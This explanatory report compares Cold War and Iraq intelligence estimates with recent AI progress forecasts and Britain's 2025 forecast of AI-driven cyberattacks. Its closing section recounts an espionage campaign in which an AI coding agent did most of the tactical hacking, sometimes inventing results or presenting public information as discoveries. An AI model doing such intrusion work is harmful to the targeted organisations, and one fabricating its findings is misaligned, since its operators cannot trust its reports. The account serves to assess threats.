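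People who saw only some of the estimates were worse off. After 1958 the CIA stopped sending its estimates to contractors, so the RAND Corporation, which did research for the Air Force, received only the Air Force's numbers. Its analysts tested their conclusions against assumptions of 150 or 250 Soviet missiles, which they thought were cautious, without knowing that some agencies expected 50. Eisenhower had an aide investigate what had happened to the bomber gap. The aide reported that the estimators had assumed a second factory that was never built, and Eisenhower felt safe resisting the alarm about missiles.

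### Aircraft and satellites

The first remedy was the U-2, a spy plane that flew at about 80,000 feet and had been photographing the Soviet Union since 1956. In August 1957 a U-2 found the Tyuratam test range, and later that month one flew directly over it. Analysts learned a good deal about testing from these flights but very little about deployment. They reasoned that such heavy missiles would have to be based near railway lines, but the planes had not photographed all the track. The flights were also politically risky, and Eisenhower stopped them for sixteen months at the height of the controversy.

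On 1 May 1960 the Soviet Union shot down a U-2 on its way to photograph suspected launch sites, including Plesetsk and Yur'ya in the north, both of which were real. The shootdown ended the flights over Soviet territory, and three months later the agencies produced the estimate on which they disagreed most.

The first Corona satellite to bring back photographs flew that August, a week after a successful test flight. It returned 20 pounds of film, which covered more of the Soviet Union than all 24 U-2 flights together. But the pictures were less sharp than the U-2's and contained no direct evidence about deployed ICBMs. A second mission, in December, photographed an ICBM site for the first time.

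In the spring of 1961 Oleg Penkovskiy, a colonel in Soviet military intelligence, told his British and American handlers that the missile gap was a hoax and that Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, was bluffing. His word alone did not settle the matter. In June the agencies lowered their figures but could not decide whether they had found so few launchers because few existed or because the satellites had not yet photographed the right places.

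Photographs from June and July resolved most of that doubt. They showed two ICBM complexes, under construction or in use, that looked so much like the test range installations that analysts knew what to search for elsewhere. Many suspected sites turned out to be empty. On 21 September 1961, in CIA's *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961), the agencies announced a "sharp downward revision" to between 10 and 25 launchers. They also forecast 75 to 125 for mid-1963, and the eventual number was 91.

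The correction came nearly four years after the first projection of 500 missiles, but only thirteen months after the first satellite film. By then John Kennedy, one of the senators who had supported the Air Force's warnings, was president. The same photographs confirmed the agencies' existing estimate of 250 to 300 medium-range missile launchers, most of them aimed at Europe, so the analysts had not exaggerated every part of the Soviet arsenal.

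Even by September, the satellites had covered only a little more than half of the most likely ICBM areas well. Two of the five confirmed or possible complexes were in places nobody had suspected, and more could have been hidden in the areas without good coverage. To judge what the satellites might have missed, the analysts reasoned from how long a site took to build. Photographs could not show what Soviet leaders wanted, and the analysts declined to give any figure beyond mid-1963. The Air Force had the same photographs but still believed there were about 50 launchers.

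Direct observation worked as well as it did because a launch complex is large, stays in one place and takes many months to build. An AI model has no such visible signs of its capabilities, so even assessors with access to one have to test it. Better access also did not end the arguments about missiles. In *CIA's Analysis of Soviet Science and Technology*, Clarence Smith contrasts an undisputed estimate of Soviet missile capabilities from November 1959 with one from October 1964, in which the agencies disagreed about both the capabilities of ICBMs and the number of deployed sites. He attributes the disagreement mainly to the extra data, which gave analysts more to interpret differently. The comparison overstates how much the agencies agreed in 1959, because that November's estimate did not project missile numbers, which they were already disputing.

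## Iraq's aluminium tubes, 2001 to 2003

In October 2002 the US intelligence agencies judged that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear weapons programme. Their main evidence was an Iraqi order for aluminium tubes, which most of the agencies believed were for enriching uranium but were actually for artillery rockets. Centrifuge specialists at the US Department of Energy had linked the tubes to an Iraqi rocket within a month of first studying them, and the government later obtained samples of the tubes. The agencies had little access to Iraq, but they had the evidence and expertise they needed to assess the tubes.

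### The surprise of 1991

The agencies had made the opposite mistake in November 1990, when they judged that Iraq would probably not have a nuclear weapon until the late 1990s, because they had not detected a formal, coordinated programme. After the Gulf War of 1991, defectors and international inspectors revealed that Iraq had been pursuing several methods of enriching uranium and had come much closer to a bomb than almost anyone had expected. The WMD Commission's *Case Study*, the Iraq chapter of a 2005 report by a presidential commission led by Laurence Silberman and Charles Robb, describes a similar error about biological weapons. The agencies had thought that Iraq might have produced up to 1,000 litres of biological agents, but in 1995 Iraq admitted to producing 30,165 litres.

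Inspectors from the United Nations and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) worked in Iraq until 1998 and dismantled much of its nuclear programme. American intelligence agencies relied on the inspectors so heavily that they had no human source inside Iraq reporting on its weapons after the inspectors left. Even so, they correctly judged in December 2000 that Iraq had taken no major steps to restart its nuclear programme. They changed their minds after learning of the tubes.

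The memory of 1991 affected how analysts read the new evidence. In 1990 they had taken a lack of evidence to mean that Iraq was far from a bomb, but by 2002 they took it to mean that Iraq was hiding its work well. The National Intelligence Council, which produces the agencies' joint estimates, later observed that analysts in 2002 feared "a surprise similar to the one in 1991". In a February 2004 speech reproduced by the Acronym Institute, CIA director George Tenet also cited the earlier underestimate as one reason for the agencies' conclusions.

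### Centrifuges or rockets

Less than 1 percent of natural uranium is uranium-235, the lighter form that a bomb needs. A gas centrifuge raises the proportion by spinning uranium gas in a thin-walled cylinder, called a rotor, at tens of thousands of revolutions per minute. The heavier uranium moves towards the wall and the lighter uranium collects nearer the centre. Each machine raises the proportion only slightly, so a weapons programme links thousands of them. The rotors must be light and very strong to survive the spinning.

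Iraq was trying to buy 60,000 tubes of a strong aluminium alloy called 7075-T6. United Nations resolutions barred it from importing such tubes because they could serve as centrifuge rotors. On 10 April 2001 the CIA wrote that the tubes had "little use other than for a uranium enrichment program". The Energy Department disagreed the next day, and on 9 May it reported that Iraq had bought similar tubes before, to make 81-millimetre rockets. IAEA inspectors had found more than 66,000 of those earlier tubes at the Nasser factory in Baghdad in 1996.

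The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Report on the U.S. Intelligence Community's Prewar Intelligence Assessments on Iraq* (2004) gives the measurements. The table compares the tubes with the two centrifuge designs that the CIA thought they resembled. Jesse Beams developed one during the Manhattan Project, and Gernot Zippe developed the other in the 1950s.

| | Tubes Iraq sought from 2001 | Iraqi rocket tubes declared in 1996 | Closest Zippe rotor | Beams rotor |
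|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 900 mm | 900 mm | 332 mm | About 900 mm |
| Inner diameter | 74.4 mm | 74.4 mm | 74.2 mm | 69.85 mm |
| Outer diameter | 81 mm | 81 mm | 76.2 mm | 76.2 mm |
| Wall thickness | 3.3 mm | 3.3 mm | 1 mm | 3.2 mm |
| Material | 7075-T6 aluminium | 7075-T6 aluminium | Another aluminium alloy | Duralumin, another aluminium alloy |

The CIA argued that the tubes were for centrifuges partly because their inner diameter was close to that of Zippe's design, and their length and wall thickness were close to those of the Beams design, which Iraq had tried before the Gulf War. It also argued that Iraq was demanding tighter tolerances, meaning smaller allowed deviations from the specified measurements, than any rocket needed. Iraq had agreed to pay up to $17.50 a tube, which the CIA considered expensive, and was buying through intermediaries to hide where the tubes were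 going.

The Energy Department's specialists agreed that Iraq could in principle turn the tubes into rotors, but thought it would be a strange choice. One analyst's first reaction was that if Iraq really planned to do this, "we should just give them the tubes". The walls were more than three times as thick as Zippe's. A CIA chart had suggested that Zippe used walls of up to about 2.8 millimetres, but Zippe told the department's analysts that they were never thicker than 1 millimetre. Nobody had made the Beams design work beyond a pilot plant, and Iraq had given it up for better machines designed with German help. Tests at the department's Oak Ridge laboratory indicated that Iraq's best prewar prototype could separate four to five times as much uranium as a machine built from these tubes. Iraq would have needed 10,000 to 14,000 of the weaker machines to make one bomb a year.

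The tolerances were tight for a rocket but looser than those Iraq had used for its own centrifuges. Thinning the walls would also have removed the precise finish that Iraq was paying for. The price was ordinary, since an American manufacturer quoted the department $19.27 for a similar tube without the tight tolerances. The Senate committee added that Iraq used front companies even for goods it could import legally, and that no intelligence showed Iraq looking for the thousands of bearings and end caps that centrifuges would require.

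### The wrong experts on rockets

The CIA did listen to some experts. The US Army's National Ground Intelligence Center, the government's authority on conventional weapons, judged the tubes a poor choice for rockets because the walls were too thick and the tolerances tighter than necessary. This made the CIA more confident that the tubes were for centrifuges.

The centre was wrong about rockets, a subject it was supposed to know. It had compared the tubes mainly with American rockets, a form of mirror-imaging, and its two main rocket analysts did not know the dimensions of the Iraqi rocket. The Energy Department had published those dimensions in August 2001, but the analysts said they had not received the report. They also did not know the specifications of the Medusa, the Italian rocket that Iraq was copying, which used the same alloy as the tubes, 7075-T6. Defense Department engineers who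 designed American rockets later told the Senate committee that this alloy was a standard material for cheap rockets around the world.

Deferring to the relevant specialists would not have settled the dispute, because they gave opposite answers. The Energy Department had the better claim to expertise on centrifuges, and the Army centre on rockets. The Energy Department turned out to be right about the rockets too, because it had checked what inspectors found in Iraq. The WMD Commission considered the centrifuge question fairly close but called the failure to recognise a rocket tube the most serious error, since the relevant facts were "known or knowable".

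### The October 2002 estimate

The agencies produced the National Intelligence Estimate on Iraq in less than a month, after senators requested it in September. The estimate took most of its section on the tubes from a CIA paper. A first draft circulated on 23 September, analysts from the agencies met on 25 September, and the estimate received approval on 1 October. The agencies did not consult outside experts. The National Intelligence Council's vice chairman later said that a panel of outside experts would have been "an amen chorus".

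The estimate said with moderate confidence that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear programme and would probably have a weapon by 2007 to 2009. Most agencies thought the tubes were "compelling evidence" of this. The estimate recorded two dissents, both in its opening summary and in longer text boxes:

- The Energy Department thought the tubes were probably for rockets, but agreed that Iraq was rebuilding its programme. It relied on other evidence, including a report that Iraq was seeking uranium from Niger. That report turned out to rest on forged documents.
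- The State Department's intelligence bureau accepted the Energy Department's view of the tubes and also rejected the main conclusion. It called the available evidence "inadequate to support such a judgment".

The State Department's bureau was right on both points. The Energy Department's specialists had refuted the main evidence that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear programme, but their department still endorsed that conclusion on weaker evidence. Britain's Joint Intelligence Committee was more cautious than most American agencies. It agreed that modified tubes would suit a centrifuge but noted that no definitive intelligence connected them with a nuclear programme.

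According to the Institute for Science and International Security (2003), senior officials first spoke publicly about the tubes in September 2002 as if no experts disagreed. After the institute revealed the disagreement, the administration acknowledged it but tried to discredit the dissenting experts' analysis.

### What the inspectors found

International inspectors returned to Iraq in November 2002 and made the tubes a priority. At Nasser they found 13,000 finished rockets made from the older tubes. Many of the remaining tubes had corroded outdoors, which explained why Iraq wanted new ones with a protective coating. The inspectors also traced the tight tolerances through Iraqi paperwork, which showed that each approved change to the rocket's design led to a matching change in the orders to suppliers. In March 2003 the IAEA's director, Mohamed ElBaradei, reported no evidence that the tubes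 were for anything but rockets, as the Arms Control Association's *Iraq Intelligence Failures* recounts. The CIA had rejected the inspectors' findings, suggesting that Iraq was fooling them. The invasion began later that month.

After the invasion, the Iraq Survey Group, the American-led team that searched for weapons, concluded that Iraq had ended its nuclear programme in 1991 and never tried to restart it. The head of Iraq's old enrichment programme said that making rotors from the tubes would have been possible but impractical. The rocket explanation did not fully fit the evidence, because Iraq had accepted lower-quality local tubes for its rockets while still trying to buy precise ones abroad. The Survey Group attributed this largely to bureaucracy and fear. The minister in charge demanded quick results, and engineers who had no time to find out why their rockets flew inaccurately tightened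 the specifications in the hope that this would help.

American analysts were poorly placed to think of this explanation. A review published by the CIA found that technical work on Iraq had stayed largely separate from work on its politics and culture. However, the Defense Department's rocket engineers had guessed part of it from experience. They told the Senate committee that inexperienced designers tend to specify more precision than they need.

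### Why the specialists lost the argument

The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence put much of the blame on the CIA's control of information. Tenet ran both the CIA and the wider intelligence community, and CIA staff wrote and delivered the president's daily briefing. Between July 2001 and July 2002 the agency produced at least nine more papers that discussed the tubes, but most went only to senior officials, so analysts elsewhere could not challenge them. Tenet told the committee he did not learn of the dispute until September 2002, nearly a year and a half after it began.

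The CIA also kept the Energy Department out of its tests. It hired contractors to spin the tubes and reported in January 2003 that they had run successfully at 90,000 revolutions per minute, the speed a centrifuge would need. A corrected report in May, after the invasion, disclosed that in 31 tests only one sample had reached that speed without visible damage, and that it ran for 65 minutes, whereas a working centrifuge has to run for years. A CIA analyst said the agency had not invited the Energy Department because "we were trying to prove some things that we wanted to prove". The CIA had also asked other contractors for a technical opinion in September 2002, but they saw only material that the CIA had chosen, and they finished in a day.

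The WMD Commission gave more weight to the analysts' assumptions. It thought their suspicion of Iraq was reasonable at first but had hardened until they were asking for proof that Iraq had no weapons. When Iraq said the tubes were for rockets, they called it a cover story, so they took evidence for rockets as evidence of deception, and no finding could have counted against the centrifuge theory. The commission also noted that when the CIA told senior officials about the disagreement, it stressed that every agency agreed the tubes could be used in centrifuges. As with Soviet missiles in the 1950s, analysts inferred what a country was doing from what it could do.

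These explanations are compatible. The CIA's position explains how its view prevailed, and the assumptions explain why the Defense Intelligence Agency and others still found that view convincing after hearing the objections. The Energy Department also weakened its dissent by accepting the estimate's main conclusion.

The role of politics is harder to settle. Neither inquiry found evidence that political pressure had changed the assessments, but the commission relied heavily on analysts' own accounts. An Energy Department analyst who denied any pressure also told the commission that the department "didn't want to come out before the war" and say Iraq was not rebuilding its programme. The Carnegie Endowment's *Intelligence Failures* (2004) argues that the sharp change between earlier assessments and the October estimate suggests undue influence but does not prove it. The CIA's view of the tubes,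 at least, began to change in April 2001, long before the public case for war.

### How accurate nuclear estimates usually are

Famous failures such as Iraq are a biased sample. The political scientist Alexander Bollfrass took a broader one, searching archives and requesting declassified files to compare how American, British, West German and East German intelligence tracked foreign nuclear programmes during the Cold War. Writing for Good Authority, a political science site, Bollfrass reports that well over 90 percent of American and British estimates were right, while half of those by the continental European services were wrong. Underestimates had been ten times as common as overestimates since the 1960s, so the overestimate of Iraq in 2002 was a rare exception. In the article, Bollfrass does not say how many estimates these figures cover or how many were easy to get right.

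*Learning to Predict Proliferation* (2021) examines a narrower question, whether the United States correctly judged which countries intended to build nuclear weapons. It covers nearly 200 assessments from 1957 to 1966 and finds that close to 80 percent of those it could test were correct. Accuracy rose from very low in the late 1950s to very high in the 1960s, which the study attributes to learning from early failures. With Iraq, however, the lesson the agencies drew from 1991 contributed to their error in 2002.

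In *Separating isotope facts from fallacies*, Bollfrass (2022) compared American, British and West German assessments of India and Argentina and found that knowing more about a government's intentions did not in itself improve accuracy. The agencies habitually exaggerated only when they expected an arms race. In the wider comparison, estimates were less accurate for large, complex programmes and for those that imported much of their equipment, even though foreign purchases should be easier to track.

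Stricter IAEA inspections, by contrast, tended to go with better estimates. Bollfrass argues that inspectors make secret work harder to hide even when they check only declared sites. The correlation could also arise because governments with nothing to hide accept stricter inspections and are easier to judge. Iraq helps to test the second explanation because the United Nations imposed inspections on it after a war. Iraq still withheld a full account of its old nuclear programme until 1995, when Saddam Hussein's son-in-law defected and inspectors obtained a large collection of documents. But inspectors recorded the Nasser rocket tubes in 1996, and that record gave the Energy Department the evidence it needed five years later.

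## AI forecasts scored by who made them

The first Soviet bomb, the missile gap and Iraq's tubes each involved one central judgement, and three cases are too few to show whether distance pushes errors in one direction. Forecasts about AI allow a larger test, because people at different distances from the research frontier have predicted what AI would achieve by specific dates, and some of those predictions can now be checked. Members of the public and superforecasters (people with proven records of predicting world events) expected too little progress. AI experts also expected too little, but usually missed by less. The heads of AI companies expected slightly too much. This order roughly fits the distance argument. But most of the questions were about benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks), and none of the groups consisted of government analysts.

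### The 2022 tournament

From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 169 superforecasters and subject experts faced 172 questions on subjects including AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. By mid-2025, 38 of the questions had known answers, and the institute scored the forecasts on them in *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*.

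The table shows the probability each group had assigned to four of the AI results, as reported in the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* MATH is a set of competition problems, MMLU is a multiple-choice exam across dozens of subjects, and QuALITY consists of questions about long passages.

| What happened | Superforecasters' probability | Experts' probability |
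|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| **Average** | **9.7%** | **24.6%** |

The experts' forecast of the gold medal was less wrong but still poor. Their 8.6 percent forecast earns a Brier score of 0.84, compared with 0.95 for the 2.3 percent forecast, on a scale where 1 is the worst possible score.

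Four misses could in principle be bad luck. If the results had been independent, the chance of all four happening would have been about 1 in 32,000 by the superforecasters' probabilities and about 1 in 500 by the experts'. But better language models helped on every test, so the results were not independent. At the other extreme, if a single cause drove all four, the chance could be as high as the smallest probability in each column, which is 1 in 43 for the superforecasters and 1 in 12 for the experts. The evidence that superforecasters tended to forecast too low is therefore fairly strong even on the least favourable assumption, but the evidence for the experts is much weaker.

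The experts may also have done better on AI because specialists tend to be optimistic about technology, rather than because they understood AI better. They also expected faster progress than the superforecasters did in climate technology, where it made them less accurate. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, when the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that take carbon dioxide out of the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, while the superforecasters had expected 0.32 million and the experts 0.60 million.

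Over all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and both were clearly more accurate than a sample of educated members of the public. Neither individual participants nor even the median of everyone's forecasts beat a simple formula that extended the current trend. This does not prove that extending trends would have predicted the AI results, because many of the questions were about rare events or slow-moving quantities.

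In an earlier contest, between 2021 and 2023, the machine learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt collected more than one round of forecasts of AI scores on MATH and other benchmarks. According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, AI experts and superforecasters both guessed too low, and superforecasters on the platform Hypermind missed by the most. Machine learning researchers had improved by the second year, but superforecasters still guessed too low. The best-calibrated forecasts were Steinhardt's own and those of the crowd on Metaculus, a forecasting website open to anyone. The crowd's success suggests that forecasters did not need inside access to do well.

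### Forecasts for 2026

In June 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute began surveying the new Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) every month. *Introducing LEAP* describes a panel of about 340 experts, 60 superforecasters and 1,400 members of the American public. The public expected less progress than the experts in 71 percent of the comparisons. Superforecasters mostly agreed with the experts, but expected less progress in 26 percent of comparisons and more in 4 percent.

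Among the experts, distance from the industry made almost no difference to their forecasts. The institute compared computer scientists, economists, industry professionals and policy specialists in pairs, question by question. It found statistically significant differences in 32 of 408 comparisons, when chance would produce about 20. This counts against the idea that people in industry foresee AI progress better. But the comparison could easily miss an advantage among people at the frontier, because only 20 of the 76 industry experts worked for OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or Nvidia.

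The institute does not appear to have published an overall accuracy score for LEAP, but AI progress has already exceeded some of the panel's forecasts. Benjamin Todd, a writer who joined the panel in August 2025, collected several of these and forecasts from elsewhere. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), he concluded that superforecasters and the public had most underestimated the previous 18 months of progress. The table combines his examples with one from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). FrontierMath is a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems, and LiveCodeBench Pro is one of competitive programming.

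| Question | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath score at the end of 2026 | Todd: 32% | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro score at the end of 2026 | Todd: 23% | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic at the end of 2026 | Superforecasters: $90 billion | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Longest time horizon at 80% success at the end of 2026 | Public: 3 hours; experts: 3.4; superforecasters: 3.5 | 3.1 hours by 8 May 2026 |
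| When AI will solve a major open mathematics problem, such as a Millennium Prize Problem | AI researchers: about 2054 | Apparently September 2026 |

Todd's two benchmark forecasts were higher than most of the panel's. Only 23 percent of LEAP's experts and 6 percent of the public expected AI to saturate FrontierMath by the end of 2030. The time horizon forecasts became outdated soonest. The institute began collecting them on 20 April 2026, when the longest horizon was 1.5 hours. Before the survey closed on 11 May, METR's measurement of a new Anthropic model, Mythos, showed nearly all the growth expected for the year.

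Expertise did little to prevent errors on the mathematics question. The forecast of 2054 is the median from a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences. By Todd's account, AI seems to have solved a Millennium Prize Problem about 28 years earlier than that, and by October 2026 it had solved hundreds of other important open problems. Todd had put the chance of such a solution by the end of 2027 at 7 percent.

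Todd gives two reasons for the low forecasts. In early 2025 it was unclear whether the faster progress seen since 2024 would last, so Todd often chose a figure halfway between the old trend and the new one. Todd also did not appreciate that, on a steady trend, a rise in a benchmark score from 2 to 4 percent is as big a step as a rise from 10 to 20 percent. Neither mistake came from a lack of access to unreleased models. Todd corrected both by the end of 2025, using information available to any government office, and made more accurate forecasts afterwards.

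Superforecasters seem to have learned too. By spring 2026, their median forecast for when a model would complete eight-hour software tasks with 80 percent success was 2028, compared with 2030 for experts and 2037 for the public. They were no closer to the AI companies than before, but they now expected faster progress than the experts did.

### Company leaders

By Todd's account, company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and anyone who took their promises for the next six months to mean the next six to 18 would have done well. The error is less small in proportion, since an event could take up to three times as long as promised. But the researchers who answered the mathematics question were wrong by decades.

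*Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), a website by AI Forecast Ledger, gives a harsher tally. By September 2026 it had scored five prominent predictions and marked four as misses. Three of the misses came from company heads. Elon Musk of xAI had expected AI to be smarter than any human by the end of 2025, Dario Amodei of Anthropic had expected it to write 90 percent of code that year, and Sam Altman of OpenAI had expected AI agents to join the workforce. The site chooses the most prominent predictions and marks each as a hit or a miss, so a claim that comes true three months late counts the same as one that is off by twenty years.

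In March 2025, Anthropic gave the White House's science office one of its boldest forecasts, saying it expected AI systems to match Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines by 2027. That forecast is still unresolved. The median LEAP expert gave AI a 60 percent chance of substantially helping to solve a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040. An official who believed Anthropic would have been better prepared, at least for mathematics.

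The scenario *AI 2027*, whose lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, had worked at OpenAI, is easier to score because it contains many numbers. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) judged that measurable progress had run at about 65 percent of the pace they had predicted, and later raised this estimate to about 75 percent. Todd puts it at 70 to 90 percent and counts the scenario among the most accurate forecasts of the period. But it predicted that the largest AI company would be earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning around $65 billion.

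### Benchmarks and real work

The forecasts can also be compared with tests of ordinary work. Epoch AI, the research group that runs FrontierMath, gives models tasks that its own staff do regularly, such as graphic design and planning research projects, and holds them to the standard it sets for people. In October 2026 the two leading models averaged 65 percent on these tasks, according to *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026). The following month, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that none of six models met the standard for an employee. The six included Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, which led Epoch's index of benchmark results.

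Hong and colleagues offer several reasons for the gap. Benchmark designers prefer tasks that are easy to grade, and they often set the difficulty by what earlier models could do rather than what people can do. Companies also sometimes train their models for the test. A forecaster who was far too low on FrontierMath might therefore have been about right if asked about office work. Todd notes that most forecasters correctly expected no large effect on GDP or employment by now.

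But scores on real work are also rising quickly. The Remote Labor Index measures how often an AI agent completes a paid freelance project at least as well as a human professional did. The best agent met that standard on 2.5 percent of projects when the index appeared in October 2025, and the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* later reported 15.8 percent for Claude Fable 5. An official who dismissed the benchmark results as hype would have missed this rise too.

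### What the scores imply for government analysts

Professional intelligence analysts have a good measured record on other subjects. *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence* (David Mandel and Alan Barnes, 2014) scored 1,514 forecasts from Canadian intelligence reports. The analysts were good at telling events that would happen from those that would not. They were also very well calibrated, meaning that events they called 80 percent likely happened about 80 percent of the time. Their main fault was underconfidence, especially on harder questions and those that mattered more for policy.

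An underconfident analyst gives 75 percent to events that deserve 90 and 25 percent to events that deserve 10, and so overestimates some probabilities and underestimates others. The Canadian record is therefore no evidence that analysts underestimate change in general. But these were forecasts of political and security developments abroad, where the recent past is often a good guide. For a technology whose time horizon doubles every few months, the same caution about departing from the recent past would produce estimates that are too low.

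The superforecasters are probably the best available stand-in for government analysts. The Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts* explains that the original ones were the most accurate 2 percent in a tournament run by IARPA, the US intelligence community's research agency. They are skilled generalists who mostly watch AI from outside, and their early forecasts were among the lowest. The resemblance is loose, though, because a government analyst may have classified information or briefings from the companies, and also has superiors to satisfy.

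The timing of the scoring makes underestimates look more common than they were. Todd graded forecasts for the end of 2026 in October. By then a forecast could already have proved too low, but it could not prove too high until the year ended. Todd's own forecast of $225 billion in revenue for the leading companies may still turn out too high. The Olympiad question has a similar problem, because a question about when something will happen can be settled only once it has happened.

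All the results also come from one period of unusually fast progress. If progress had slowed in 2024, the cautious forecasters would have scored best without knowing anything more, much as the superforecasters came closer than the experts on hydrogen. The scores are good evidence that outsiders underestimated progress on AI benchmarks between 2021 and 2026, but they only weakly suggest that outsiders will always do so.

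Testing governments directly requires dated AI forecasts from their own analysts. Few are public, but Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published one in 2025 about AI-driven cyberattacks.

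## Britain's 2025 forecast of AI-driven cyberattacks

In May 2025 the NCSC, part of Britain's signals intelligence agency GCHQ, forecast how AI would change cyberattacks by 2027. It expected more attacks by familiar methods, and thought it unlikely that AI would carry out an advanced attack from start to finish without skilled people. Most of the forecast has held up so far, but attackers automated their work sooner, and with fewer resources, than the NCSC expected.

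### Two assessments and a yardstick

The NCSC had published an earlier two-year forecast, *The near-term impact of AI on the cyber threat*, in January 2024. It predicted that AI would mainly help attackers deceive people, for example with phishing emails free of spelling mistakes, but that writing malicious software, finding flaws in code and moving through a network after a break-in would still depend on human expertise. The NCSC assumed there would be no "significant breakthrough in transformative AI" in the period.

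The NCSC published the second forecast, *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027*, on 7 May 2025. It drew on classified intelligence as well as industry, academic and public sources. At the launch, the minister Pat McFadden said the government was "declassifying an intelligence assessment", Tech Monitor reported.

Both forecasts use an official scale that ties words to probabilities. The UK government's *Explaining Uncertainty in UK Intelligence Assessment* (2025) lists seven terms: remote chance (up to about 5 percent), highly unlikely (10 to 20), unlikely (25 to 35), realistic possibility (40 to 50), likely or probable (55 to 75), highly likely (80 to 90) and almost certain (95 or more). Analysts use words because most of their judgements are not based on quantitative data, and exact percentages would look too precise.

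Under the same guidance, analysts rate their confidence separately as high, moderate or low. Confidence reflects the quality of the evidence and how easily the judgement could change, so an analyst can give an event a 30 percent chance on strong or weak grounds. The NCSC published no confidence ratings with its 2025 judgements, but it warned that AI was changing fast and that "Technical surprise is likely."

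The yardstick works only if readers who repeat a forecast keep its exact wording. The NCSC wrote that AI tools would "almost certainly" make attackers better at exploiting known flaws, which means a probability of at least 95 percent. Tech Monitor's article changed this to "likely", lowering the probability to 55 to 75 percent.

### The judgements

The table lists the main judgements of May 2025 and their status in early December 2026. "To 2027" could mean to the start or the end of that year, so some of the judgements may apply for another year.

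| Judgement | NCSC's term | Probability | Result so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI makes attacks more frequent and intense | Almost certain | 95% or more | Held from autumn 2026, unclear before |
| The increase comes from existing techniques, not new ones | Highly likely | 80–90% | Held |
| Attackers exploit known flaws faster | Almost certain | 95% or more | Held, according to officials |
| The most significant development is AI help in finding and exploiting flaws | Highly likely | 80–90% | Probably held |
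| AI attack tools reach more kinds of attacker | Highly likely | 80–90% | Held |
| Critical systems become more vulnerable to advanced attackers if defences lag | Realistic possibility | 40–50% | Open |
| Only highly capable states can use AI to the full in advanced operations | None given | None given | Looks too slow |
| Fully automated, end-to-end advanced attacks | Unlikely | 25–35% | Not yet reported, but much closer |
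| Technical surprise | Likely | 55–75% | Too vague to score |

The number of correct forecasts is not very impressive. Five of the assessment's six key judgements contain the words "almost certainly", and some of those were hard to get wrong, such as the judgement that poor security would give attackers more opportunities to misuse AI. As with the CIA's estimates, a high success rate on easy questions is weak evidence of an analyst's skill. The judgements about automation and about which attackers would benefit are more informative.

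### The espionage campaign of September 2025

The first important test of the forecast came four months after its publication. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (November 2025) describes an operation that the company detected in mid-September and attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group used Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, against about 30 organisations, including technology companies and government agencies, and broke into a few.

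Anthropic estimated that the AI did 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work. It searched for weaknesses, exploited them, moved through the networks and sorted the stolen data by value. People chose the targets and approved the important steps, such as the move from searching to breaking in. In one example, the AI worked for one to four hours and the human operator for two to ten minutes.

People still made the main decisions, so this was not the fully automated attack that the NCSC had called unlikely. The operators also had to catch the model's mistakes. It sometimes invented results or presented public information as a discovery, which Anthropic called "an obstacle to fully autonomous cyberattacks". The NCSC had also expected skilled attackers to experiment with automating parts of an attack. But it had not led readers to expect that AI would do most of the tactical work in a state's espionage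 campaign before the end of the year.

The NCSC's view of what attackers would need was less accurate. It had said that only highly capable states with money, expertise and "quality training data" could fully use AI in advanced operations, while most other groups would adapt commercial or open models. The group that Anthropic caught was state-backed, but it used a commercial product and mostly standard security tools, and wrote its own code to connect them. Weaker groups could copy that approach far more easily than they could train a model.

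The January 2024 forecast did worse here. Its table of how much AI would help different attackers over the next two years listed only a "minimal uplift" in moving through a network after a break-in, even for the most capable states. Anthropic's account describes AI doing much of that work 20 months later.

Anthropic's figures are based only on the use of its own model. The company also had a commercial interest in publishing them, since its report argued that Claude is crucial for defence, though admitting that spies had used Claude risked bad publicity. The *November cyber roundup* from ICAEW, a British accountancy body, mentions Google research from the same period that found existing AI attack tools were not very successful and still in a testing phase. Both accounts could be accurate, since a few break-ins among 30 targets is a modest result.

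### "Not years, it is months"

On 22 June 2026 the cyber agency heads of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, issued a joint warning. The NCSC's chief executive, Richard Horne, signed the warning, NSA's *Five Eyes Cyber Security Agencies Statement* (2026), 13 months after the NCSC published its own forecast. The agencies expected the most advanced models to exceed industry's expectations and to transform both attack and defence. "The timeline is not years, it is months," they wrote, adding that assumptions about cyber risk could become outdated just as quickly.

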